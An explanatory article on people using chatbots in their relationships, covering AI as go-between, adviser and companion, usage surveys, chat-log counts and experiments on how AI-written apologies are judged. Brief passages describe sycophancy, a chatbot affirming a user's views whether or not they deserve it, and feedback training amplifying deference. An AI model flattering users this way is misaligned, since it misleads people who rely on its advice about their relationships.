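# Using AI to manage personal relationships, and the effects of relying on it

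## What is meant by using AI to manage relationships?

Using AI to manage relationships means using a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech, in one's dealings with partners, friends and relatives, or as a companion itself. Some people use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.AI, built to act as a friend, partner or character.

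### Go-between, adviser, counterpart

An AI system can play three roles in a person's social life. It is a go-between when it writes or edits what one person sends another, an adviser when it interprets what a partner or friend says or does and suggests how to respond, and a counterpart when the user talks to it for company or comfort. The same person can use it in all three roles within days, as Ruth, an invented user, does here.

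On Monday Ruth misses her boyfriend's birthday dinner because of work. She is sorry, but every apology she types sounds defensive, so she pastes her draft into ChatGPT, asks for a gentler version and sends that. On Wednesday he replies that it's fine. Ruth pastes his message into the same chat and asks whether he is still angry. ChatGPT suggests waiting until they meet, and on Thursday evening she brings it up in her own words. On Saturday he is away and she can't sleep, so she turns on voice mode and talks for forty minutes about her job and her mother. She doesn't want advice, and she doesn't use the conversation to write to anyone.

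Monday's apology is an example of AI-mediated communication, which means messages between people that an AI has written, changed or suggested. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) quotes the definition by Hancock and colleagues, in which a program acts on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The practice is older than ChatGPT. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) gives "smart reply" systems, which suggest short answers to emails and texts, as an early example.

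In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about such use between romantic partners, including apologies like Ruth's. They call undisclosed use a "covert triad". In Ruth's case, her boyfriend believes that only two people are talking, and only Ruth knows that AI is a third participant. Search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" favoured hidden and disputed use, so the collection is good evidence of how people use AI in relationships but not of how often they do.

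Ruth's Wednesday question is an example of what Wan and Hwang, following earlier work by Meng and colleagues, call AI-guided communication. The user asks for a strategy, such as whether to apologise or stand firm after an argument, but chooses the wording herself. Older classifications leave little room for this. Sundar and Lee's scheme, which *IMAGINE* (2022) reproduces, divides AI in one-to-one communication into a "converser", which talks with the user, and a "co-author", which helps the user write to somebody else. Ruth's Saturday and Monday uses fit one category each, but her Wednesday question doesn't fit either very well.

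The roles need to be considered separately because different things can go wrong in each. When AI acts as a go-between, much depends on whether the recipient knows and whether he would mind. An adviser has usually heard only one side of the story, so sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they deserve it, is a particular worry. When AI is the counterpart, there may be no other person in the exchange, and the main question is how the habit of talking to it affects the user.

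These uses are hard to separate in practice. Wang and Luppi hold that correcting spelling doesn't change a conversation between two people, but that AI becomes a third party once it interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why. By that test, the help with Ruth's apology already included some advice, because choosing a gentler wording requires guessing how he will take it. The type of product doesn't determine the AI's role either. Among the companion-chatbot users in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a man whose wife of 20 years had cheated on him asked a character named Rick what to do. A woman who talked to another character, Gackt, about her boyfriend and her sexuality treated it as confidant, friend and adviser at once. Ruth found her Saturday company in a general-purpose assistant.

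### From ELIZA to assistants with voice and memory

People confided in computer programs decades before any program could write a usable apology. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scanned each sentence a user typed for keywords and replied using a rule attached to the highest-ranking one. One rule looked for "you" followed later by "me" and put the words in between into a stock phrase, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

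ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who repeats the patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly appear to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. This assumption helps the patient keep what Weizenbaum called the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood".

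In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the chatbot ELIZA and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that students and colleagues told the program about problems in their relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy with it after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. This is an early case of anthropomorphism, which here means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine, and is now called the Eliza effect.

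In 1967 Weizenbaum offered the anecdote as a sign of the program's success. By 1976 the same experience troubled him, and he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The evidence was thin for so strong a conclusion, because it came from informal observation around one laboratory and new users were instructed to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum noted that the replies quickly deteriorated when a user dropped that role.

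Companionship became a mass-market product much later. Microsoft's XiaoIce was an early large-scale case. Its developers measured engagement by the number of conversational turns in a session, according to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources. The company Luka released Replika in November 2017. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces Replika to a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. Free users got a "friend", and paying users could have a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Character.AI, whose app appeared in 2023, let people build their own characters from fiction or real life.

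A product's label doesn't reliably show how people use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a tool for any task. It later added voice and optional memory, and users found that they could turn the assistant into a companion by talking to it as one. Li and colleagues observe that a user may begin with practical questions and gradually move to self-disclosure, which means sharing private thoughts, feelings or experiences.

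### How a chatbot comes to sound caring

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes letters, novels and forum threads in which people comfort one another, so a sympathetic reply is a likely continuation of a sentence like "my boyfriend forgot my birthday". But a model trained only to predict text is an unreliable companion, because it might continue the complaint instead of answering it.

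Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of requests with good answers. People then compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Li and colleagues, this method can amplify both supportive language and deference, which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use but also more likely to agree when it should not.

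The company that sells the chatbot adds the last layer. It can place written instructions ahead of every conversation, giving the chatbot a name, a backstory and a manner. It can also store facts about the user and insert them into the text the model processes before replying. If the chatbot asks Ruth on Saturday how Thursday evening went, the question may come from a saved note.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, compared two spoken versions of ChatGPT that differed only in their written instructions, one professional and one emotionally expressive. Automated classifiers marked about 43% of the expressive version's messages as empathetic, against 29% for the professional one. Ordinary ChatGPT in text, with no special instructions, reached 47%. The classifiers were themselves language models,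 so the percentages are safer to use for comparing versions than as exact counts, but they suggest that warmth is not limited to products sold as friends.

### What researchers measure

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer social contact than one wants, which differs from being alone. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire called the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its eight-item form asks how often statements such as "People are around me but not with me" apply, and someone with a busy social life could well answer "often" to that one. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, a survey of Iranian students, includes this item. The short form agrees closely with the original 20 items (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Large surveys can use just three items; *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10)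 in Ecuadorian adults* gives "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" as an example.

Fang and colleagues combined the eight-item form with three other questionnaires, and these four measures, or close relatives of them, recur throughout the research.

| Measure | What it captures | Range | Average near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated or left out | 1–4 | 2.22 |
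| Social contact | How often and how well one connects with family and friends | 0–5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the AI, and distress when it is not available | 1–5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Use that is hard to control and harms other parts of life | 1–5 | 1.20 |

All four are self-reported. The team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, and the averages for both are near the bottom of their scales. Most participants had little of either, and a small shift in the average can hide a large change in a few people. A high score for problematic use is not a diagnosis of addiction.

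### How to read the studies

A cross-sectional survey questions people only once, so it can show that lonely people use chatbots more, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once. It can show whether chatbot use in March was associated with loneliness in June, although something else may have caused both. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, and researchers can attribute later differences to the conditions.

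To compare sizes across different questionnaires, researchers use a common scale. For two groups it is usually *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores around the average. For loneliness in the Fang trial it was 0.77 points at the start, so a *d* of 0.2, which by convention is small, would be a difference of about 0.15 points on the four-point scale. Put another way, about 58% of the higher group would score above the other group's average, where 50% would mean no difference. For trials of therapeutic chatbots Li and colleagues cite a pooled effect on depression of 0.64, which they call moderate; the corresponding share is about 74%. (That figure is Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.)

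Studies usually report associations as β. Standardised β is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the predictor is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the calculation stay the same. A β of 0.2 is also small. The *p*-value often reported beside it is how often chance alone would produce an association at least that strong. In a large study, even a tiny β can have a very low *p*-value.

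The finding that heavy users are lonelier shows why a study's design matters as much as the number it reports. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 adults were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open topics, but did not randomly assign how long they talked. Participants' daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, and those who talked longer were lonelier at the end (β = 0.03, *p* < 0.0001), after adjusting for their loneliness at the start. The team lists age and daily time as the variables it converted to standard deviations, so loneliness appears to have been 0.03 points higher on the scale for each extra standard deviation of daily time.

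Long conversations may have made people lonelier. But people who were growing lonelier may have talked for longer, or an event such as a breakup in the second week may have caused both the loneliness and the longer conversations. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule out these possibilities, because a breakup in the second week would have come after the first questionnaire.

Another coefficient of 0.03 from the same trial is more likely to reflect a causal effect. People randomly assigned personal topics ended up lonelier, by that amount, than people assigned open topics, and random assignment means their loneliness could not have determined which topic they got. However, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished, and if the topic influenced who dropped out, the remaining groups were no longer alike. The analysis also held daily time constant, although people with open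 topics talked longer (6.0 minutes a day against 5.1). Adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can reintroduce some of the bias that randomization removed. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, the holidays or the season could explain the drop.

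## How many people do it, and for what?

About one in ten US adults uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and about one in 25 uses one for companionship. These figures come from the Pew Research Center's (2026) survey of 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and they are the best available for the general public. Other pollsters report shares of up to a third. Those figures may be accurate, but they include much broader use, such as asking ChatGPT for amusement or trying a companion app once.

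### What the surveys counted

Pew Research Center asked people whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, then asked the 49% who do about a list of purposes. Of these users, 20% said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and 8% "for companionship". That is 10% and 4% of all adults, compared with 42% who use chatbots to search for information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%.

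Pew's list had no item for writing to other people, but YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adults in early April, found that 20% had used AI to write an email to someone. That figure includes emails to anyone, such as a landlord, and excludes text messages, so it is only a rough guide to how many people let AI write to friends and family. In the same poll, 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter, and half said they would not consider asking AI about one.

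A much larger number comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which classifies 27% of US adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". Elon University ran the survey with the Washington Post from 18 to 22 May 2026, and the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 members of its online panel to find 1,000 such users. To qualify, a person had to use chatbots at least occasionally and to have used one for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months. The label is confusing because the most common of these purposes was entertainment and few of the people who qualified mainly use a companion chatbot. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% and Character.AI for 1%.

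Multiplying the share for each purpose by 27% gives a rough figure for all adult internet users.

| Purpose, past six months | Share of "companion users" | Share of adult internet users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
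| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The results for advice (10%) and loneliness (5%) are close to Pew's 10% and 4%. This is partly luck, because the questions and time periods differ, but it suggests that the two polls differ more in their definitions than in the behaviour they found. More men than women qualified as companion users (30% against 24%), but the men were much more likely to have ticked entertainment. By this calculation, about 10% of both men and women use AI for personal advice, and roughly 7% of men and 4% of women use it for company when lonely.

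The best British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 UK adults who were about to take part in an experiment reported their earlier use of AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support". A third had used it that way in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% used AI designed for companionship.

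The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had joined a study that involved talking to an AI every weekday for four weeks. People who dislike chatbots probably didn't sign up. That could inflate the 33% considerably, because heavy AI users in the sample were 11 times more likely than others to have sought such conversations.

### Why the percentages are so far apart

How often people do something matters as much as whether they have ever done it. In the British sample, 33% had done the activity in the past year, but only 4% did it daily. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) shows a similar spread. Of 1,000 US adults polled in May, 35% had ever used a companion app, but 10% had used one only once and 8% called themselves frequent users.

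Even so, Verasight's 35% is hard to believe. Pew found that 3% of adults use Character.AI, and the Elon figures imply about 2% (8% of the companion users had used it in the past six months). Other companion apps would need a very large unnoticed audience to make up the difference. Verasight asked, "Have you ever used AI companion apps?", and some people who said yes may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

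The form of a question also changes the answer. In Elon University's survey, 20% of the companion users ticked loneliness on a list of purposes, but 38% of the same people agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Unlike the list, the statement had no six-month limit, and it is easier to agree with a ready-made sentence than to pick an item from a list. Similarly, 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they could also call AI a tool, but 31% said they considered it a friend when the question was only about friendship.

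The surveys also differ in who answers them. Pew interviewed some people by telephone, whereas the Elon survey covered only internet users who belong to an online panel. Pollsters can weight such a panel to match the population on age, sex and education, but correcting for its members' interest in technology is much harder. News reports can also describe the group too broadly. An article about the Elon poll carried by Newsday applied the 27% to "Americans", although the figure describes adult internet users.

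Estimates of romantic use vary the most. The Wheatley Institute's *Virtual Valentines?* (2025) reports that nearly one in five of 3,000 people surveyed in the United States had chatted with an AI romantic partner at least once. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a later survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 by the same institute and the Institute for Family Studies. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% said they regularly talked to a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. The Elon figures imply that only about 4% of internet users under 45 had used AI for romantic chat even once in six months. Differences in age groups and questions don't seem enough to explain the gap, and the 15% figure needs confirmation from another pollster.

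### What conversation logs add

Surveys depend on people's memory and candour, but companies that run chatbots can classify what people type. By that measure, personal matters are a small part of the total. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%) were far more common. Games and role-play made up 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

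These numbers contradict the popular claim, made in a Harvard Business Review article, that "Therapy and Companionship" is the top use of generative AI. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, points out on the blog forklightning that the ranking came from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to post about an AI that helped them through a divorce than about one that converted a recipe, so forum posts are a poor measure of how common each use is.

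*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. Most of these involved advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user. In about 6% of them, the user asked for guidance on what to do in their own life, and 12% of those conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, concerned relationships.

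Chat logs can also miss some relationship uses. Ruth's apology to her boyfriend would probably count as writing in the ChatGPT study, and her question about his reply might count as practical guidance. Only her Saturday conversation clearly belongs in the 1.9%. Anthropic removed content-creation tasks before its 2025 count, so that count may also leave out drafted messages. A company's rules also affect what appears in its logs. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, which helps explain why such role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. The company warns that products built for companionship may show very different patterns.

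Relationships can be the subject of few messages even if many people ask AI about them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel once a month and about spreadsheets every day adds almost nothing to the relationship category, but can truthfully tell a pollster that they use AI for personal advice. Zhao and colleagues have both kinds of data for 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations, but about four in five of the users reported having used AI for social purposes (20.2% said they never had).

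A small share of a very large total can also be a lot of people. By mid-2025 ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, and more than 700 million people used it each week, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 1.9%, that is about 47.5 million messages a day on relationships and personal reflection, or 332 million a week. The number of people behind them depends on how many such messages each person sends:

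people per week = 332 million ÷ messages per person per week

If each person sends ten of these messages, that makes 33 million people, or about 5% of weekly users. If a few people have long and frequent conversations and send 50 each, the total is still nearly 7 million. At three each, it is 111 million. The 1.9% figure alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

The totals have grown since then, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company passed 1 billion in 2026. The 1.9% may also have changed. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports OpenAI data showing that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. That doesn't show that people talk more about their relationships, since non-work messages also include homework and recipes.

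### Dating

People discuss using AI as a go-between most openly in dating. The Associated Press (2026) reported in June that daters who had adopted AI most commonly used it to draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies. Some also used it to write their profiles or tried AI matchmaking services. The report is a set of interviews, so it can't show how common any of this is, but the people interviewed disagreed about what is acceptable.

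Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student, could see the benefit of using AI for an opening line but would consider it a "small red flag" if later messages were AI-written too. Clara Sullivan, 22, would not reply to someone she knew was sending them. Dani Cohen, 27, would rather get an AI-written goodbye after a few dates than hear nothing. Jake Clay, 30, said that fewer friends now text him for help interpreting a message because they ask a chatbot instead.

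For *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, Match Group surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 between 13 April and 8 May 2026. Of these, 64% could see AI helping them date. The most popular tasks were keeping a conversation going and building a stronger profile (27% each), followed by starting a conversation (26%) and planning a date (24%). But 47% took a negative view of AI in romantic contexts, and negative views of dating an AI outnumbered positive ones by about four to one. Two in five respondents, and 51% of women aged 18 to 24, would refuse to date someone who uses a companion app.

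Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, sells the kind of help that its respondents approved of. Hinge offers AI-powered conversation starters and profile feedback, and Tinder has an AI feature that suggests matches. Companion apps, which the respondents disliked, compete with dating apps for single people's time. These commercial interests are a reason to look closely at how the company presents its results.

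The 64%, for example, measures whether people can imagine AI helping, not whether they use it or would want a date to use it, and no single task appealed to much more than a quarter. Among companion app users aged 18 to 24, 38% gave building genuine connection as a reason and 45% gave boredom and entertainment, although Match Group writes that people who try these apps are "rarely" looking for connection. Those percentages come from very few people, because only 12% of that age group had tried an app in the past three months. Even if half the sample was under 25, that would be about 60 users.

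Other evidence makes some of the survey's findings more believable. One in five singles turned to AI for deeper personal advice, close to YouGov's 25% for advice on a personal matter, while 60% turned to friends and 60% to family. The refusals also fit what several of the Associated Press's interviewees said, although people who tell a pollster they would refuse something may act differently when they like someone.

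Axios reports that the marketing agency VML found 49% of its Gen Z respondents had a "meaningful relationship with AI", and that more than a third could imagine falling in love with an AI. The 49% figure deserves less trust because an agency that advises brands benefits from attention-grabbing findings about young consumers, and a student who depends on ChatGPT for coursework could reasonably call that relationship meaningful. When Pew asked specifically about companionship, 7% of adults under 30 said yes.

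## What happens when AI writes the messages?

People think less of someone who sends them an apology or a thank-you if they know AI wrote it. If nobody tells them, they usually assume the sender wrote it and think no less of them. Both findings come from randomised experiments, most of which asked people to imagine a message from an invented character. Reactions in interviews are more mixed, and some people see a partner's or parent's use of AI as a sign of care.

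### Why effort matters

A personal message carries information partly because it takes effort to write. Suppose that on Monday night Ruth's boyfriend doesn't know whether she is sorry or only wants to avoid a row. A careful apology helps him decide if a sorry Ruth is much more likely to write one than an indifferent Ruth. Say the sorry Ruth would do it 8 times in 10 and the indifferent Ruth 2 times in 10 (the numbers are invented). If he thought the two equally likely beforehand, then after reading the apology:

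chance that she is sorry = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose both Ruths have a chatbot that writes a careful apology in ten seconds. The sorry Ruth sends one 9 times in 10, and the indifferent Ruth sends one 7 times in 10 because it takes almost no effort. If he knows about the chatbot and receives the same apology, he can be only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, sure that Ruth is sorry, which is barely better than a guess.

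This reasoning comes from signalling theory, which economists developed to explain when people should believe what others convey about themselves. Zhu and Molnar (2025) apply it to AI in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. A signal is more credible when it is hard to fake, is easy to verify and takes the sender time or effort, which is why a handwritten apology counts for more than a text. AI weakens the signal in all three ways, because anyone can use it to produce a fluent apology, readers can't reliably tell that it was used, and the message takes hardly any time to write.

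A message is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would find it harder to write than a sincere person would, so effort alone isn't quite the right measure. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that people expect warmth to come easily to warm people. On that view, an hour of struggling for words might even count slightly against Ruth. On both accounts, an apology is less informative when a tool like AI makes apologising easy for everyone.

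### One apology, three versions

If Ruth's boyfriend receives a short, gracious apology from her, she may have written it herself, or ChatGPT may have written it, whether or not she tells him about ChatGPT.

Khadpe and colleagues asked 280 people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then texted to apologise, thank them, blame them or brag. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, but only half the participants saw a label saying that John had AI's help with parts of the message. All participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

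| John's message | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The drops for the apology and the thanks are large (a *d* of about 1.3 and 0.9, calculated from the averages and standard deviations). The small rises for blame and bragging could easily be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes any message, kind or unkind, weaker evidence about John, rather than making him look like a bad person.

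Their other experiment, with 119 people, tested this idea more directly. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers combined the two ratings with the formula used above for Ruth, so a score of 0.5 means the message reveals nothing about the writer's warmth. An unlabelled apology scored 0.75 and a labelled one 0.50. The score for blame rose from 0.39 without a label to 0.50 with one, but that change was not statistically significant. There is therefore much better evidence that disclosure makes an apology seem less warm than that it makes an accusation seem less harsh.

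Participants mostly gave forgiving answers when asked why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the other person. They still rated his warmth more than a point lower for the apology, and they also thought he was less competent.

Researchers had found the same penalty with simpler tools. Khadpe and colleagues trace it to a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they knew the hosts had used AI to write their profiles. A year later, Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation with smart replies went badly, people who knew AI was involved held the other person less responsible. This gives some support to the idea that people shift blame onto AI. Later work by Hohenstein and colleagues found that smart replies made people's language more positive,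 but that people were seen more negatively by anyone who thought they were using smart replies.

In the first experiments on AI-written apologies, in 2023, Glikson and Asscher found that people considered such apologies less authentic and less sincere and were less willing to forgive, according to Zhu and Molnar's summary. The penalty was milder when the sender had used AI only to translate or to correct grammar. But light editing may still be penalised, because Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty" for messages written with AI's help as well as for those AI wrote entirely. The penalty isn't limited to apologies. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

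### When nobody mentions AI

The remaining version, in which Ruth keeps quiet, is probably the most common. Zhu and Molnar tested it with 647 American adults, who imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny application, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four, at about 230 words each. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that AI had written the whole message and Alex had changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told the last group nothing about AI.

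Participants rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers put the ratings on a common scale with an average near zero. Alex scored 0.39 when participants knew Alex had written the message and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used AI. The gap (*d* = 1.69) is large enough that about 95% of the first group would rate Alex above the second group's average. Participants who were told nothing about authorship gave a rating of 0.43, indistinguishable from the rating for a human author. Telling participants that Alex might have used AI lowered the rating to 0.13.

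From these averages Zhu and Molnar worked out how strongly the third group suspected AI. They assumed that an unsure reader's impression is a weighted mix of the two certain ones:

chance of AI = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%

They consider this naive, because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the 46% counts people who used AI at least once, so it isn't directly comparable to a 20% guess about one message. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably not for every message on those days. People are more likely to use AI for a polished 230-word email than for a two-line text, so 20% could still be too low, but it isn't absurd. The readers who heard nothing about AI are better evidence of naivety, since their ratings imply that the possibility of AI use didn't affect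 them at all.

Using AI oneself doesn't seem to make people more likely to suspect it in others' messages. Molnar's article in The Conversation describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans aged 18 to 84, this time with messages that included an emailed apology. People who used AI at least every other day were slightly more lenient when they knew the sender had used it, but no more suspicious when nobody mentioned AI.

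Judging by the experiments, Ruth seems better off not telling him that she used AI. Her apology would be worth as much as one she wrote herself, and telling him would work against her. But neither Khadpe and colleagues nor Zhu and Molnar tested what happens if the recipient finds out later. The accounts Wang and Luppi collected suggest that this can be much worse than being told. One woman discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. In the most popular reply to her post, the commenter objected mainly to the lying. A discovery like that also changes how someone reads old messages, including any their partner wrote alone.

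The participants also knew almost nothing else about John and Alex. Ruth's boyfriend has known her for some time, so one text is a small part of what he knows about her. The experiments may exaggerate the effect of a single AI-written message in a long relationship. They more closely resemble the situation of someone judging a new match on a dating app.

### When the wording is better

These experiments keep the words the same and change only the information about who wrote them. That is the right way to isolate the effect of disclosure, but Ruth opened ChatGPT because her own drafts sounded defensive. She was choosing between a clumsy apology of her own and a better one written with help, and an experiment with identical texts can't show which would have been better received.

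Caplan (2026), in *'Hey Siri, Help Me Get a Date'*, reports on an experiment at Christopher Newport University that let the wording vary. David Roaché and Lindsey Hicks had 168 adults produce a message asking someone on a date. Some wrote it themselves, some had AI write it and some edited an AI draft. Judges rated the AI-written messages as more effective, friendlier and more explicit. One human message offered dinner at the weekend with "My treat!", while an AI-written example said the writer had been thinking about getting to know the other person better.

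The measure helps to explain the result. Roaché describes it as how well a text let someone know that the sender wanted to spend time with them, and a chatbot is good at stating a purpose plainly. The measure does not cover whether the recipient would say yes. Roaché recommends that people edit the AI's draft to sound more like themselves, partly because a date who liked the texts may be disappointed in person.

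### Apologies, breakups and other hard messages

People who use AI for difficult messages often say they have the feeling but not the words. Wang and Luppi call the work of turning a feeling into language "articulation labor", and argue that a person can let AI do this work while the feeling remains their own. One user they quote knew he was sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. Another compared using AI to choosing a nice greeting card. But the feeling and the wording aren't always separate. Some users worked out what they felt only while typing to ChatGPT, and a suggested sentence may change the feeling it describes.

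Recipients tended to disagree. In Wang and Luppi's collection, which leans towards disputes, negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones. Some recipients felt that the effort of finding words was part of the apology. Another noticed that all the long, emotional messages had begun to sound the same. If many people send similar apologies, recipients can learn less from the wording about the person apologising, even when nobody suspects AI.

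AI can work better when both people know it is being used. One couple who kept arguing about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate each side to the other. The woman who described this thought it helped because neither of them "had to be the bad guy". Both also knew the words were the AI's, so neither had reason to feel deceived.

Someone writing a breakup message is mainly trying to be clear without being cruel, whereas someone apologizing is trying to show warmth. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?*, interviewed 21 people who had ended a romance (12) or a close friendship (9) in the previous three years. Before the breakup, they had wanted help thinking it through, an honest outside opinion and sometimes encouragement to go ahead. During it, they needed to stay direct as the conversation got heated. Afterwards, they wanted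 comfort and company.

The interviewees could imagine AI helping at each stage, including with wording and tone, though they also had concerns. They mostly described what AI could do rather than what it had done, so the study shows where people want help but not whether AI-written breakups hurt less. The effort argument gives one reason they might do less damage than AI-written apologies. The recipient mainly needs to know the decision, and "I don't want to continue this" is informative even if a machine phrased it. They may still mind that the sender didn't write the message personally after two years together.

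### Why some people see care instead

Wan and Hwang's interviews seem to contradict the experiments. Most of their 26 participants saw other people's use of AI in a relationship as a sign of effort. Kelly, 26, almost cried when she learned her mother had asked AI how to talk to her, because her mother "was working so hard to get closer to me". Only a few called the practice insincere or perfunctory.

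Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what the AI did. Wan and Hwang studied AI as an adviser, and their participants disliked AI-written text in close relationships and found it machine-like. The experiments, by contrast, were about AI-written text. Zhu and Molnar's participants learned that Alex had not changed a single word, which amounts to telling them that Alex made no effort.

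Kelly's mother made an obvious effort, so the effort argument predicts both reactions. Recipients respond to how much work they believe the other person did, and AI can be evidence of more work or less. Wang and Luppi noticed something similar in a woman who was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but eventually decided it showed he cared.

The difference also has less flattering explanations. All of Wan and Hwang's participants used AI for this purpose, and people tend to be generous about their own habits. But The Conversation's finding that frequent users are only slightly more lenient suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't explain the whole difference. Some participants were also imagining how they would feel rather than describing actual reactions. Culture could matter too, since 21 of the 26 participants were Chinese, while the main experiments used participants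 in the United States or recruited online in English.

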